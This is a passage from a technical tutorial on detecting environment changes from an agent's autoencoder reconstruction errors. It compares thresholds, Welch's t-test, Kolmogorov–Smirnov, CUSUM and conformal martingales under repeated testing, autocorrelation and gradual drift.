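
If the threshold is the 99th percentile of errors from the unchanged environment, the robot raises an alarm whenever a new average exceeds 1 + 2.33 × 0.2 ≈ 1.47.

The rule works for any error distribution, but the errors in normal operation must have the same distribution as the calibration errors. The rule also needs plenty of calibration data. With 500 errors, the 99th percentile depends on the five or so largest, and the true share of normal errors above it can easily be as low as 0.3% or as high as 2%. The calibration images should not be images the autoencoder trained on, because errors on those tend to be lower, and a threshold based on them gives more false alarms than intended.

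Statisticians call this kind of rule a Shewhart chart, after its inventor, who worked on industrial quality control. Xie and colleagues cite a result that, for a given rate of false alarms, this rule has the highest probability of detecting a change at the step when it occurs. The result is for a threshold on the likelihood ratio, which amounts to the same rule when the change is a rise in a Gaussian mean. However, the rule is slow to detect small changes because it ignores all earlier observations. If every average rises by 0.2, about 9% of them exceed the threshold, and the mean wait for an alarm is 11 averages. If every average rises by only 0.05, the share exceeding the threshold goes from 1% to 1.9% and the mean wait falls from 100 averages to 53, so a single alarm is poor evidence of a change.

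Some detectors count how many recent observations exceed a limit. *Sequential drift detection in deep learning classifiers* (Ackerman, Dube and Farchi, 2020) describes one by Lindstrom and colleagues. Counting helps, but it discards how far each error lies from the limit. Among 1,000 averages, 10 are expected to exceed the 99th percentile in normal conditions, and about 19 after a rise of 0.05. If the robot raises an alarm at 19 or more, which keeps the chance of a false alarm just under 1%, it detects the rise only about half the time. Comparing the mean of the same 1,000 averages with the mean of an equally long reference window would detect the rise more than 99% of the time.

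A percentile threshold also misses changes that affect only the lower part of the error distribution. Suppose half of the robot's frames show bare walls, which have low errors, and someone covers the walls with posters. The errors on those frames may double and still stay below the threshold. Like any one-sided rule, a percentile threshold misses a fall in the errors too.

### Welch's t-test

Welch's t-test compares the means of two windows. Let the reference window contain *N*₁ errors with mean *ē*₁ and standard deviation *s*₁, and the current window *N*₂ errors with mean *ē*₂ and standard deviation *s*₂. The test divides the difference between the means by an estimate of its standard error, which is how much that difference typically varies by chance:

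$$t = \frac{\bar e_2-\bar e_1}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1^2}{N_1}+\dfrac{s_2^2}{N_2}}},\qquad
\nu = \frac{\left(\dfrac{s_1^2}{N_1}+\dfrac{s_2^2}{N_2}\right)^2}{\dfrac{(s_1^2/N_1)^2}{N_1-1}+\dfrac{(s_2^2/N_2)^2}{N_2-1}} .$$

The second number, ν, is the degrees of freedom. It determines which Student *t* distribution to compare *t* with. When ν is low, the standard error is itself uncertain, so *t* has to be larger to be significant. Software uses *t* and ν to compute the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the true means are equal. The agent raises an alarm if the p-value is below the significance level, here 0.01.

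With two windows of equal size *N*, ν lies between *N* − 1 and 2(*N* − 1). It reaches the upper limit when the variances are equal and approaches the lower limit when one variance is much larger than the other. *T TEST*, a manual page from NIST, the US standards institute, gives an example with two samples of 249 values whose standard deviations are 6.4 and 480. There ν is very close to the lower limit of 248, whereas a test that assumes equal variances would use 496.

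Caselles-Dupré and colleagues chose Welch's t-test for S-TRIGGER because they had no reason to expect equal variances in two environments. They prefer a p-value to a threshold on the error itself because the size of the errors depends on the environments. If all errors double, *t* stays the same. They also describe the p-value as an interpretable way to control recall, the share of changes that the detector finds. The significance level does affect recall, but so do the size of the change and the number of errors. It fixes only the rate of false alarms, and only when the test's assumptions hold.

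Suppose the robot compares 25 averages, or 50 seconds of driving, from each side of a possible change. If the second mean is 0.2 higher and both standard deviations are 0.2, then

$$t = \frac{0.2}{\sqrt{0.04/25+0.04/25}} = \frac{0.2}{0.0566} \approx 3.5,\qquad \nu = 48 .$$

At significance level 0.01 with 48 degrees of freedom, the robot raises an alarm if *t* is above 2.68 or below −2.68. It detects this rise, which has a p-value of about 0.0009. If the second mean is only 0.05 higher than the first, *t* is about 0.9 and the p-value is 0.38, so the robot raises no alarm.

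These are measured rises, which differ by chance from the true rise. If the true rise is 0.2, the robot will sometimes measure 0.1 and sometimes 0.3, and the test will detect the change about 80% of the time. This probability is called the test's power. For a true rise of 0.05, the power is about 4%.

To find the sample needed for more power, let δ be the true rise and σ the standard deviation. With large windows, the robot raises an alarm if the measured rise exceeds 2.58 standard errors. For this to happen 90% of the time, the true rise must lie another 1.28 standard errors higher. The standard error is σ√(2/*N*), so

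$$\delta = (2.58+1.28)\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}}
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
N = \frac{2\,(3.86)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

For σ = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, *N* is roughly 480 averages on each side of the change, or 16 minutes of driving before it and 16 minutes after. *N* is proportional to 1/δ², so detecting a rise half as large takes four times as many averages.

| Rise in the mean | *t* with 25 averages per side, if measured exactly | Averages per side for 90% power |
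|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 120 |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 480 |
| 0.025 | 0.4 | 1,900 |

Besides independence, the test assumes that the window means are approximately Gaussian. Individual reconstruction errors are rarely Gaussian because they cannot fall below zero and often have a long upper tail. Averages of many errors are closer to Gaussian, which is one reason to run the test on batch averages. Some data-stream detectors use a test based on Bernstein's inequality, which also compares means but does not need the Gaussian assumption.

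Neither test can detect a change that leaves the mean the same. If the robot moves from rooms of medium difficulty to a mixture of very easy and very hard ones, the spread of its errors may double while the mean stays at 1. The numerator of *t* still varies around zero, so Welch's test raises an alarm about 1% of the time, however long the windows are.

### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares whole distributions. For every error level *e*, let *F*₁(*e*) be the share of reference errors that are at most *e*, and let *F*₂(*e*) be the same share for the current window. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two curves,

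$$D = \max_e\,|F_1(e)-F_2(e)| .$$

For two large windows of *N* independent errors each, the agent raises an alarm at significance level 0.01 if *D* is greater than 1.63√(2/*N*). This threshold is the same for every continuous distribution of errors, so the test does not assume that the errors are Gaussian.

If the standard deviation of Gaussian averages doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 around the same mean, the true gap between the curves is 0.16, which exceeds the limit once each window contains about 200 averages. The change is harder to detect for the linear autoencoder with a small shift and less scatter, whose mean error stayed at 0.01. Its error distributions differ by at most 0.09, so each window needs more than 600 errors for a gap of this size to be significant.

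The test's generality makes it less sensitive to particular changes. In the robot's example with 25 averages per side, *D* must exceed about 0.46 to signal a change. A rise of 0.2 produces a true gap of only 0.38, so the test will often miss a change that Welch's test usually detects. A test that compares only the variances would detect the doubled spread about three times in four with just 25 Gaussian averages per side.

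The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is least sensitive to changes in the tails of a distribution. Suppose a new object appears in one frame in a hundred and raises the error of that frame tenfold. The cumulative distributions of the errors before and after the change then differ by at most 0.01, and the test needs over 50,000 errors per window to detect the change. A threshold somewhat above the normal errors would catch the first such frame. The test and the threshold can complement each other, but an agent that runs both gets false alarms from both.

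The one-sample version of the test compares one window of errors with a fixed formula for the distribution. Chandy, Schifano and colleagues (2025) warn in *Nonparametric Block Bootstrap Kolmogorov-Smirnov Goodness-of-Fit Test* that people often misapply it. A common mistake is to fit a distribution, such as a Gaussian, to the errors and then test the same errors against it using the standard limits, which are no longer correct. Comparing two windows of measured errors avoids this mistake, but not the other common misuse they list, which is applying the test to data in which each value depends on earlier ones.

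### Many tests, many false alarms

A significance level of 0.01 applies to a single test, but an agent that wants to notice a change promptly has to test again and again. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues recommend running their test continually because it needs little computation. If the environment never changes and the agent carries out a thousand independent tests at level 0.01, it raises ten false alarms on average. As Ackerman and colleagues explain, the probability of no false alarm in *w* independent tests at level α is

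$$(1-\alpha)^w .$$

For α = 0.01 and *w* = 1,000, the chance of no false alarm is about 0.00004, so at least one is almost certain. After only 69 tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is one half.

When real changes are rare, most alarms can be false. Suppose one test in a thousand follows a real change, and the test has a power of 80% and a false alarm rate of 1%. Over a thousand tests, the agent can expect 0.8 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so only about 7% of its alarms are correct. Ackerman and colleagues make a similar point about published evaluations. One false alarm per 100 observations may look acceptable in a short experiment, but if changes are rare, a user might need a rate of one per 5,000 to trust an alarm.

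If the robot tests after every new average, two successive windows of 25 share 24 averages, so their results are nearly the same. The expected number of false alarms in a thousand tests is still ten, but they come in bursts, and the formula for independent tests no longer gives the probability of at least one false alarm. A fixed reference window also makes the tests dependent, because if its mean is low by chance, every later comparison is biased towards an alarm.

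The simplest correction is to divide the significance level by the number of tests. With a thousand tests, each one uses a level of 0.00001, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 1%. At this level, the robot needs about 1,040 averages per side, instead of 480, to detect a rise of 0.05 with 90% power. The correction also requires a fixed number of tests, which an agent that runs indefinitely doesn't have.

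Ackerman and colleagues use a method without this limitation, the change point model of Ross and Adams. At each step *t*, it splits the entire history at every possible point, computes a two-sample statistic for each split and keeps the largest. If the largest statistic exceeds a limit *h*ₜ, the method reports a change and gives the split that produced it as the probable time of the change. Simulations determine the limits *h*ₜ so that, if there has been neither a change nor an alarm so far, the chance of a false alarm at the next step is always α, however long monitoring has run. This guarantee depends on the observations being independent.

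### Mean time between false alarms

For an agent that monitors continually, the mean time between false alarms describes performance better than the significance level of a single test. Statisticians call this mean time the average run length to false alarm, and its reciprocal is the false-alarm rate. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) gives a theoretical reason for using it. The probability of an alarm before the change is well defined only if one assumes a probability distribution for the time of the change, while the mean time to an alarm when no change occurs does not require that assumption.

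If tests are independent and each has level α, the mean time between false alarms is 1/α tests. A robot that tests every 50 seconds at level 0.01 has a false alarm about every 83 minutes on average. That may be tolerable if an alarm only makes the robot slow down, but not if each alarm triggers an hour of retraining. The time between false alarms also varies widely around the mean. If false alarms are equally likely at every step, a robot with a mean of 1,000 hours between them has almost a 10% chance of a false alarm in its first 100 hours.

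A longer time between false alarms means a longer detection delay. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, give the classic lower limit for this trade-off. Let γ be the required mean number of observations before a false alarm. For independent observations and large γ, no method can have a mean delay, in the worst case over the time of the change, below approximately

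$$\frac{\log\gamma}{I},$$

where log is the natural logarithm and *I* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old. If a Gaussian mean rises by μ standard deviations, *I* = μ²/2, and the limit becomes 2 log γ/μ². In Halme and Koivunen's example, μ is 0.5 and γ is 1,000, so the formula gives a delay of about 55 observations. Raising γ to a million only doubles the delay to 110. Halving μ, by contrast, quadruples it, which is the same inverse-square law as for Welch's test.

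With a percentile threshold, reducing false alarms lengthens the detection delay much more than necessary. For the robot's rise of 0.2, or one standard deviation, the mean delay is 11 averages when there is one false alarm per 100 averages. Raising the threshold to get one false alarm per 1,000 increases the delay to 55 averages, whereas the formula gives about 14. CUSUM, which accumulates evidence from step to step, approaches the formula's limit when the error distributions before and after the change are known in advance. Conformal martingales accumulate evidence without that knowledge. An agent rarely knows what errors a new environment will produce, so its detection delays will probably be longer than the formula gives.

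### Successive errors are not independent

All the numbers so far were calculated for independent errors, but one agent's successive observations are closely related. At ten frames a second, a robot in front of a cluttered shelf receives dozens of almost identical images, and if one has a high error, so do its neighbours. A thousand such frames contain far less information about the average error than a thousand frames from random places and times.

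A simple model of this is the first-order autoregressive series. Each error's deviation from the mean equals ρ times the previous deviation plus fresh noise. Neighbouring errors then have correlation ρ, and errors *k* steps apart have correlation ρᵏ. For any stationary series with correlation ρₖ at distance *k*, the effective sample size is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+2\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right)\rho_k}.$$

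*A Framework for Initial Transient Detection and Statistical Assessment of Convergence* (2025) uses this formula for simulations of fluid flow. It gives the number of independent values whose mean would be as precise as the mean of the *N* correlated ones. In a long autoregressive series, the sum approaches ρ/(1 − ρ), and the formula simplifies to

$$N_{\text{eff}} \approx N\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}.$$

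With ρ = 0.9, a thousand errors are worth 1,000 × 0.1/1.9 ≈ 53 independent ones.

A test that ignores the correlation between successive errors divides by a standard error that is too small. At ρ = 0.9, the true standard error is more than four times the calculated one, so *t* varies more than four times as much as it should. Applied to two windows of a thousand single-frame errors from an unchanged environment, Welch's test at a nominal level of 0.01 raises a false alarm about 55% of the time. Averaging over batches of 20 frames reduces the problem, but neighbouring averages still have a correlation of about 0.3, and with 25 averages in each window the false-alarm rate is about 5% instead of 1%.

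Caselles-Dupré and colleagues compare randomly collected states from each environment, which largely removes the correlation between neighbouring samples. A robot on patrol has only its latest consecutive frames, which are correlated, so it may not have the same false-alarm rate.

A similar problem arises in medical trials that compare two treatments in a single patient. In *Some t-tests for N-of-1 trials with serial correlation*, Tang and Landes (2019) adjust the standard error and the degrees of freedom for the serial correlation ρ. In their tables, with 12 paired measurements and 80% power, the smallest detectable difference is 0.77 standard deviations if the measurements are independent and 5.43 if ρ is 0.8. The adjusted tests clearly outperformed the usual t-tests in their simulations, though they urge caution when there are only a few observations. An agent has many more observations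 than a patient, so it can estimate ρ better, but its errors may not follow a first-order model.

Sources disagree about what dependence does to the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) applies the test to a measure of language models' uncertainty about each successive word fragment, and argues that dependence only weakens the test's power because the test is "distribution-free". But that property concerns the shape of the distribution and does not protect against dependence. *Instability and Information* (2015) reports an experiment in which two correlated series from the same model with identical settings gave p-values that were too low and fell further as the series became longer. The mistake matters little for most of the language-model data, where the median correlation between neighbouring values was 0.06, but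 it would matter a great deal at 0.9.

The most direct remedy is spacing, or keeping only every *k*th error. If the robot keeps every twentieth error, the correlation between neighbours falls from 0.9 to 0.12. The 50 errors kept from 1,000 are worth about 39 independent ones, which is about a quarter less information on the mean than the full 1,000 provide. In *Instability and Information*, p-values returned to normal only slowly as the spacing grew, so a designer should check the remaining correlation.

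To use all the errors, the robot divides the series into long blocks and treats each block's average as one observation. *SiZer for time series* (2007) similarly uses about √*N* groups to estimate how precise a mean is. A thousand errors would give about 32 groups of about 31 frames, but longer blocks are safer if the correlation is strong. The alarm has to wait until enough blocks are complete. Averaging also hides changes in the spread or upper tail of single errors, so there is much less reason to use a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on block averages.

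Chandy and colleagues use blocks in a different way, to correct the limits of the one-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. They draw blocks of consecutive observations at random, join them into artificial series that preserve the short-range dependence, and set the limit from the variation of the test statistic across these series. The common rule for block length, the cube root of *N*, gives blocks of ten for a thousand errors. At ρ = 0.9, errors ten steps apart still have a correlation of 0.35, so these blocks would be too short. Chandy and colleagues note that the length should ideally depend on how strong the dependence is.

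None of these remedies works well if the dependence lasts longer than the window. If the robot records its reference errors in the morning and its current errors in the afternoon, all the errors in each window are recorded in the same light, so spacing them out within the window cannot show how much errors vary between times of day.

Calibration on whole episodes can account for both dependence between errors and repeated testing, without a model of either. An engineer runs the complete detector, including all its repeated tests, through many episodes in the unchanged environment and records the largest value of *t* in each. The threshold is the value that only 1% of episodes exceed. However, each episode counts as only one observation, no matter how many frames it contains. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of episodes cause a false alarm, the engineer needs about 300 independent test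 episodes with no false alarms. The episodes must also cover the normal range of conditions, and the engineer has to repeat the calibration if the agent's policy changes.

### What a p-value does not measure

A p-value does not measure the size of a change, because it also depends on the number of errors. Suppose the robot compares two full days of driving, with 43,200 averages each, and the mean has risen by 0.005. If the averages were independent, *t* would be about 3.7 and the p-value about 0.0002. This p-value is smaller than the 0.0009 for the rise of 0.2 over 25 averages, although that rise was forty times larger. *The ASA Statement on p values* (2017), by the American Statistical Association, warns against inferring a larger or more important effect from a smaller p-value.

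A confidence interval is more informative than a p-value about the size of a change. In the example with 25 averages per side, the 99% interval for the rise runs from 0.05 to 0.35, so the change could be modest or large. For the two days of driving, it runs from about 0.0015 to 0.0085, and even the upper end is tiny compared with the ordinary variation of 0.2. A high p-value does not show that the environment is unchanged. The test gave a p-value of 0.38 for a measured rise of 0.05, but with so few averages it would miss a real rise of that size 96% of the time.

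A p-value also does not measure how much a change matters for the task, because the reconstruction errors used to compute it do not measure this. An engineer who knows how much the error usually rises when performance worsens can test for a rise larger than that amount, rather than for any rise above zero. However, the engineer has to measure the robot's performance as well as its reconstruction errors to find that amount.

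## Analysis and simulation of gradual change

A test that compares two windows of errors works best when the environment changes between them. If dust collects on a lens over weeks, the lens is almost equally dusty in two neighbouring windows, so the difference between their errors can stay too small to detect however dirty the lens becomes.

### Two adjacent windows

Suppose the mean error rises by *r* at every step. The agent compares its latest *w* errors with the *w* errors just before them, and both windows move forward with time. Each error in the current window arrives *w* steps after the matching error in the reference window, so the two means differ by *rw* on average. The standard error of the difference is *s*√(2/*w*), where *s* is the standard deviation of the errors. The expected value of Welch's *t* is therefore

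$$t \approx \frac{rw}{s\sqrt{2/w}} = \frac{r\,w^{1.5}}{s\sqrt{2}} .$$

This formula does not include the time since the drift began. If *r* = 0.0001 and *w* = 100, *t* stays near 0.35 for the robot's two-second averages (mean 1, standard deviation 0.2). This is true even after 10,000 averages, or about five and a half hours, when the mean error has doubled from 1 to 2. The drift raises the chance of an alarm in any one test from 1% to about 1.5%.

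Longer windows help because *t* grows with *w*^1.5. For 90% power, the expected *t* must be about 3.9, which requires windows of roughly 490 averages, or 16 minutes, each. If the drift is half as fast, the windows must be about 1.6 times as long. For any fixed window length, some drift is too slow to detect, and the designer has to choose the length without knowing the drift's speed. One way to avoid choosing a fixed length is to use adaptive windows, which lengthen while the data look stable.

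Another is the change point model, which Ackerman and colleagues adopted in place of a detector that compared the two halves of a sliding window of 40 batches. If the errors have drifted steadily since monitoring began, the model's best split lies near the middle of the history, so both samples grow as the history gets longer. After 1,000 averages, the robot would compare the first 500 with the last 500, and the expected *t* would be about 4. The model tries many splits and therefore needs a higher limit, which offsets part of this gain.

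The monitored quantity can miss slow drift for the same reason that comparing adjacent windows can. Ackerman and colleagues first measured the distance between each batch of images and the previous batch, using a classifier's internal features. They switched to the distance from the training images, expecting this to make changes easier to identify. Under slow drift, consecutive batches hardly differ, while the distance from the training images keeps growing. Reconstruction error from a frozen autoencoder already measures change relative to the training data, since those data fix the model. Comparing adjacent windows of the error loses this advantage. A rolling alarm limit, such as three standard deviations above the recent mean, also loses it because the limit rises with the errors.

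### A fixed reference and its price

With a fixed reference window, the difference between the means is *r* times the number of steps between the windows. For the same drift and windows of 100, *t* reaches about 3.5 when the windows are 1,000 averages apart, and it continues to rise as the distance grows.

However, a fixed reference also accumulates harmless change. Suppose someone fits a different bulb and the mean error rises permanently by 0.1. With adjacent windows, *t* climbs to about 3.5 as the change passes through them and returns to zero within 200 averages. With a fixed reference, *t* stays at about 3.5, so the robot keeps raising alarms about the bulb, and a real fault may go unnoticed among them.

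Recording a new reference after each harmless change is the obvious remedy, but it discards the evidence of slow drift collected so far. If the robot renews its reference every 500 averages, *t* never gets much above 1.8. An agent could keep both a recent reference and an old one. An alarm from the old one alone would then suggest a slow change, though somebody would still have to decide when the old reference was no longer useful.

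### A model that keeps learning

An autoencoder that continues to train is itself a moving reference. The two-number example, with data close to a diagonal and a variance of 0.01 across it, shows how much this can hide. Let the data drift across the diagonal by *r* = 0.0001 per step. The autoencoder keeps its direction but updates its estimate of the mean after each observation, moving it a fraction *h* of the way towards the new value. If *g* is the average gap between the true mean and the estimate, then

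$$g_{t+1} = (1-h)\,g_t + r ,$$

and the gap settles where the drift adds as much as learning removes, at *g* = *r*/*h*. With a learning rate *h* of 0.01, the estimate lags by 0.01, so the drift adds (*r*/*h*)² = 0.0001 to the expected squared error. That is an increase of 1%. After 10,000 steps the data have moved by 1.0, or ten standard deviations, and a frozen autoencoder's error would be about a hundred times its old value.

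Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, derive the same kind of lag for running averages of a classifier's results. If old results lose 1% of their weight per step, the average trails a steady drift by 99 steps. (The figure above is 100 because it measures the gap just before the update.)

A sudden change temporarily raises the error of a model that keeps learning. If the data jumped by 1.0 at once, the error would rise about a hundredfold and the excess would halve about every 35 steps, leaving a few hundred steps in which to detect the change. When the data moves the same distance over 10,000 steps, the excess stays below a ten-thousandth of its peak after a sudden jump.

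Tuning the model for accuracy does not solve the problem. A higher learning rate shortens the lag but makes the estimated mean noisier. In this example, a rate of about 0.016 gives the lowest average error, and at that rate the drift adds even less to the error than before. A deep autoencoder's error will not follow such a simple equation, but it should behave similarly if the autoencoder learns new images faster than the environment changes.

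An agent could still detect the change in other ways. The estimated mean has moved by almost 1.0, so the agent could compare the current model with a saved copy, or monitor the error of a frozen copy while another copy learns. It could also test the current model on stored old observations. In this example the error on them would have risen about a hundredfold too, though a large network might still reconstruct them well.

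Wan, Liang and Yoon (2024), in *Online Drift Detection with Maximum Concept Discrepancy*, tested a detector that encodes samples from adjacent blocks of 300 observations, compares the codes, and then retrains the encoder on the recent data. Its F1 score was 1.00 for a sudden change in a mixture of two Gaussians. When the mixture changed linearly over 600 or 1,200 observations, the score fell to 0.44, while an older method with a fixed measure of similarity scored 0.71.

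The analysis above predicts a result of this kind, but the scoring exaggerates it. Wan and colleagues label every block within a transition as changed. The detector's precision of 0.99 and F1 of 0.44 imply that it flagged a little over a quarter of those blocks. It may have reported most transitions once and then stopped, and one report per transition would be enough for many agents.

### A steady shift and a growing share

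For the same rise in mean error, the best statistic depends on whether every error rises slightly, as with dust on the lens, or a growing share of errors rises a lot.

Suppose single-frame errors are Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2, and a frame with the new object has an error near 3. The table compares a stream in which every error rises by 0.02 with one in which 1% of frames show the object. The last two rows give the number of independent frames needed for a 90% chance of an alarm. The mean test uses a significance level of 0.01 and treats the old mean as known.

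| | No change | Every error up by 0.02 | 1% of errors near 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 99.5th percentile | 1.52 | 1.54 | 3.0 |
| Frames needed, testing the mean | – | 1,500 | 1,900 |
| Frames needed, alarm at any error above 2 | – | millions | 230 |

An upper limit on individual errors can therefore reveal the new object long before the mean error does. If the share of frames containing the object grows by one percentage point every 1,000 frames, the first of these frames appears after about 400 frames on average, when the mean error has risen by only 0.008. This advantage depends on the new errors being well above the ordinary ones and on checking errors one at a time, since averaging over 20 frames turns a single error of 3 into a rise of 0.1.

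Prati and de Faria model the new environment's growing share of observations as an S-shaped curve. One full transition width before the curve's midpoint, that share is already 1.8%. An alarm raised then is early or late depending on which point the experimenter counts as the change.

An older set of simulations shows how much the growth rate matters. Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, trained a classifier on handwritten digits with one digit left out, then used change point models to monitor its confidence over 100 batches of 20 images. The missing digit could appear from batch 51 onwards. Its share was either constant, at 25%, 50% or 100%, or rose by five percentage points every batch or, in the slowest scenario, every three batches. They ran each scenario 50 times for each of eight digits.

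The gradual changes took longest to detect, and the slowest took much longer than the one in which the unknown digit's share rose to 100% by five percentage points per batch. Delays were also long when the share jumped to only 25%. Few changes went undetected. Much of the delay occurs because the new images arrive slowly. Ten images of the unknown digit arrive within half a batch if it replaces the others at once, but take about four batches at five points per batch and seven in the slowest scenario. The monitored score was also imperfect, because the classifier was sometimes more confident about the unknown digit than about familiar ones. Reconstruction error may not have this flaw, so the ranking of the scenarios probably applies to it better than the delays do.

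### CUSUM

The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small excesses that no single window would find significant. Let μ₀ be the mean error in the familiar environment. After each new error *e*ₜ, the agent updates a running sum,

$$S_t = \max\bigl(0,\; S_{t-1} + e_t - \mu_0 - k\bigr),$$

and raises an alarm when *S*ₜ exceeds a threshold *b*. The allowance *k* is the first of the method's two settings. It makes the sum fall on average while nothing has changed, and the usual choice is half the smallest rise worth detecting. The threshold *b* is the second setting, and it trades false alarms against delay. The maximum with zero stops a long quiet period from building up a deficit that later evidence would have to overcome. To detect falling errors as well, the agent runs a second sum with the signs reversed.

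For the robot, setting *k* = 0.025 and *b* = 4.4 gives about one false alarm per 10,000 averages if the averages are independent and Gaussian. With the drift of 0.0001 per average, the mean rises above the allowance after 250 averages. Ignoring noise, the sum then grows with the square of the time elapsed and reaches the threshold about 550 averages after the drift began, when the mean has risen by 0.055. A fixed-reference test on windows of 100, run once every 100 averages at level 0.01, produces false alarms at the same rate, but its expected *t* reaches the limit only about 800 averages into the drift.

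This small allowance requires an accurate μ₀. A mean estimated from 100 averages has a standard error of 0.02. If the estimate is 0.02 too low, false alarms occur about once every 800 averages instead of once every 10,000.

CUSUM also uses a fixed reference, so the different bulb would trigger it too. If the agent lets μ₀ follow the recent errors with learning rate *h*, the average excess settles at *r*/*h*, and the sum trends upward only if *r*/*h* exceeds *k*. With *h* = 0.01 and *k* = 0.025, any drift slower than 0.00025 per average goes undetected, including the drift in this example.

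### Conformal test martingales

Calculating CUSUM's false alarm rate requires knowing the distribution of the errors. Conformal test martingales avoid this requirement by replacing each error with its rank. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) applies the method to the reconstruction error of a VAE.

The method first computes the VAE's reconstruction errors on a calibration set that was not used in training. The p-value of a new observation is the share of calibration errors at least as large as its error. If nothing has changed, the p-values are spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the errors. If errors rise, small p-values become more common.

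A gambler now bets against "no change". The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each observation by a factor that depends on the p-value and averages 1 when p-values are uniform. One such factor is

$$\varepsilon\, p^{\,\varepsilon-1}, \qquad 0<\varepsilon<1 .$$

For ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the wealth by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. Three successive p-values of 0.01 turn 1 into 125. (An error larger than every calibration error would give a p-value of zero and infinite wealth, so the usual practice is to add one to both counts in the share.)

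The bound on false alarms holds because the game is fair. While nothing changes, the average wealth of many such gamblers stays at 1. If more than a fraction α of them ever reached 1/α and stopped there, the average would exceed 1. So if the alarm is set to go off at a wealth of 100, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most 1%, however long monitoring lasts. This result, Ville's inequality, is stronger than a lower limit on the mean time between false alarms, under which a false alarm can still be certain to happen eventually.

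Aggressive bets reduce the wealth quickly in an unchanged environment, typically by about 18% per observation with ε = 0.5. If the change comes at the start, three p-values of 0.01 are enough for an alarm. After 100 normal observations, 15 are needed, and after 1,000, 123 are needed. Cai and Koutsoukos reduce the loss by averaging over all values of ε, which includes very small bets. Another option is to run a CUSUM on the logarithm of the wealth, so that old losses no longer count. *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) does this, but it has to tune the alarm threshold by experiment because Ville's inequality does not apply to the CUSUM statistic.

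The choice between a fixed and a moving reference matters here too. The standard version ranks each new error among all errors so far, and *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) splits this rank into the parts that come from before and after the change. Suppose a sudden change follows 1,000 familiar observations and every new error exceeds every old one. The first new p-value is close to 0.001. After another 1,000 observations, half the pool is new, and the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5.

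An early change is even harder to detect, because the pool then contains few errors from familiar data. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) includes simulations in which many runs of such a martingale failed to detect a harmful change, even when some normal data came first. The paper also reports that these martingales do not in general distinguish harmful changes from benign ones.

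Steady drift contaminates a growing pool less badly, because the latest errors remain higher than most of the earlier ones. While the drift continues, the pool's mean rises by at most half as much as the mean of the latest errors. Once the drift stops, the pool's mean approaches that of the latest errors, and the evidence of change fades.

A fixed calibration set avoids the contamination, but the p-values are then not independent, because every new error is compared with the same calibration sample. Kuang and Xia (2026) analyse this problem in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*. If the calibration errors happen to be low, all later p-values tend to be too small, and a gambler can profit even when nothing has changed. Kuang and Xia correct for this by working out the exact distribution of each rank given the previous ones. They also prove that a calibration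 set of fixed size limits the power of every method whose false-alarm guarantee holds for any error distribution. This is plausible because with 100 calibration errors, for example, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, however strange the observation.

### Monitoring for changes that start late

*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, October 2026) addresses the losses that a gambler suffers during a long quiet period. It builds on a fixed-reference martingale that Shaer and colleagues introduced the same year, which deducts a penalty from every bet in case the reference sample is unrepresentative. With 1,000 reference scores and the settings used in the experiments, a bet gains on average only if the mean rank moves from 0.5 to beyond 0.539. For Gaussian scores, this requires a rise of about 0.14 standard deviations, or 0.44 with 100 reference scores. A smaller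 permanent rise gives the gambler no profitable bet, but steady drift eventually exceeds the required rise.

The new detector divides its initial wealth among many gamblers, one for each possible starting time. Each gambler holds its cash until its starting time and then begins to bet, so the one who starts just after a change has lost nothing beforehand. Later gamblers receive smaller stakes, so they need more growth to trigger the alarm. The delay in detecting a change grows only with the logarithm of the length of the quiet period before it, whereas for a gambler who always makes the same bet, the delay typically grows in proportion to that length. Liu and colleagues prove that no detector with a fixed limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm can avoid the logarithmic growth.

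The simulated scores are Gaussian with standard deviation 1. The mean jumps by 1, 1.5 or 2 in the sharp tests, and rises by 0.015, 0.03 or 0.05 per step without limit in the gradual tests. The change begins after 0 to 4,000 normal scores. Each setting is run 100 times, with an alarm when the wealth reaches 20. The table gives some of the median delays in steps.

| Change in the mean | Normal scores before it | New detector | Earlier fixed-reference detector | Growing pool |
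|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump of 1 | 0 | 22 | 24 | 31 |
| Jump of 1 | 4,000 | 54 | 216 | 227 |
| 0.015 per step | 0 | 65 | 64 | 67 |
| 0.015 per step | 4,000 | 88 | 179 | 197 |
| 0.05 per step | 0 | 31 | 33 | 38 |
| 0.05 per step | 4,000 | 47 | 126 | 146 |

All three methods perform similarly when the change comes at the start. When it comes after 4,000 normal scores, the new detector detects jumps about four times as fast as the earlier fixed-reference detector, and drift two to three times as fast. For the slowest drift, the scores have risen by 1.3 standard deviations at the new detector's median alarm time, compared with 2.7 at the earlier detector's.

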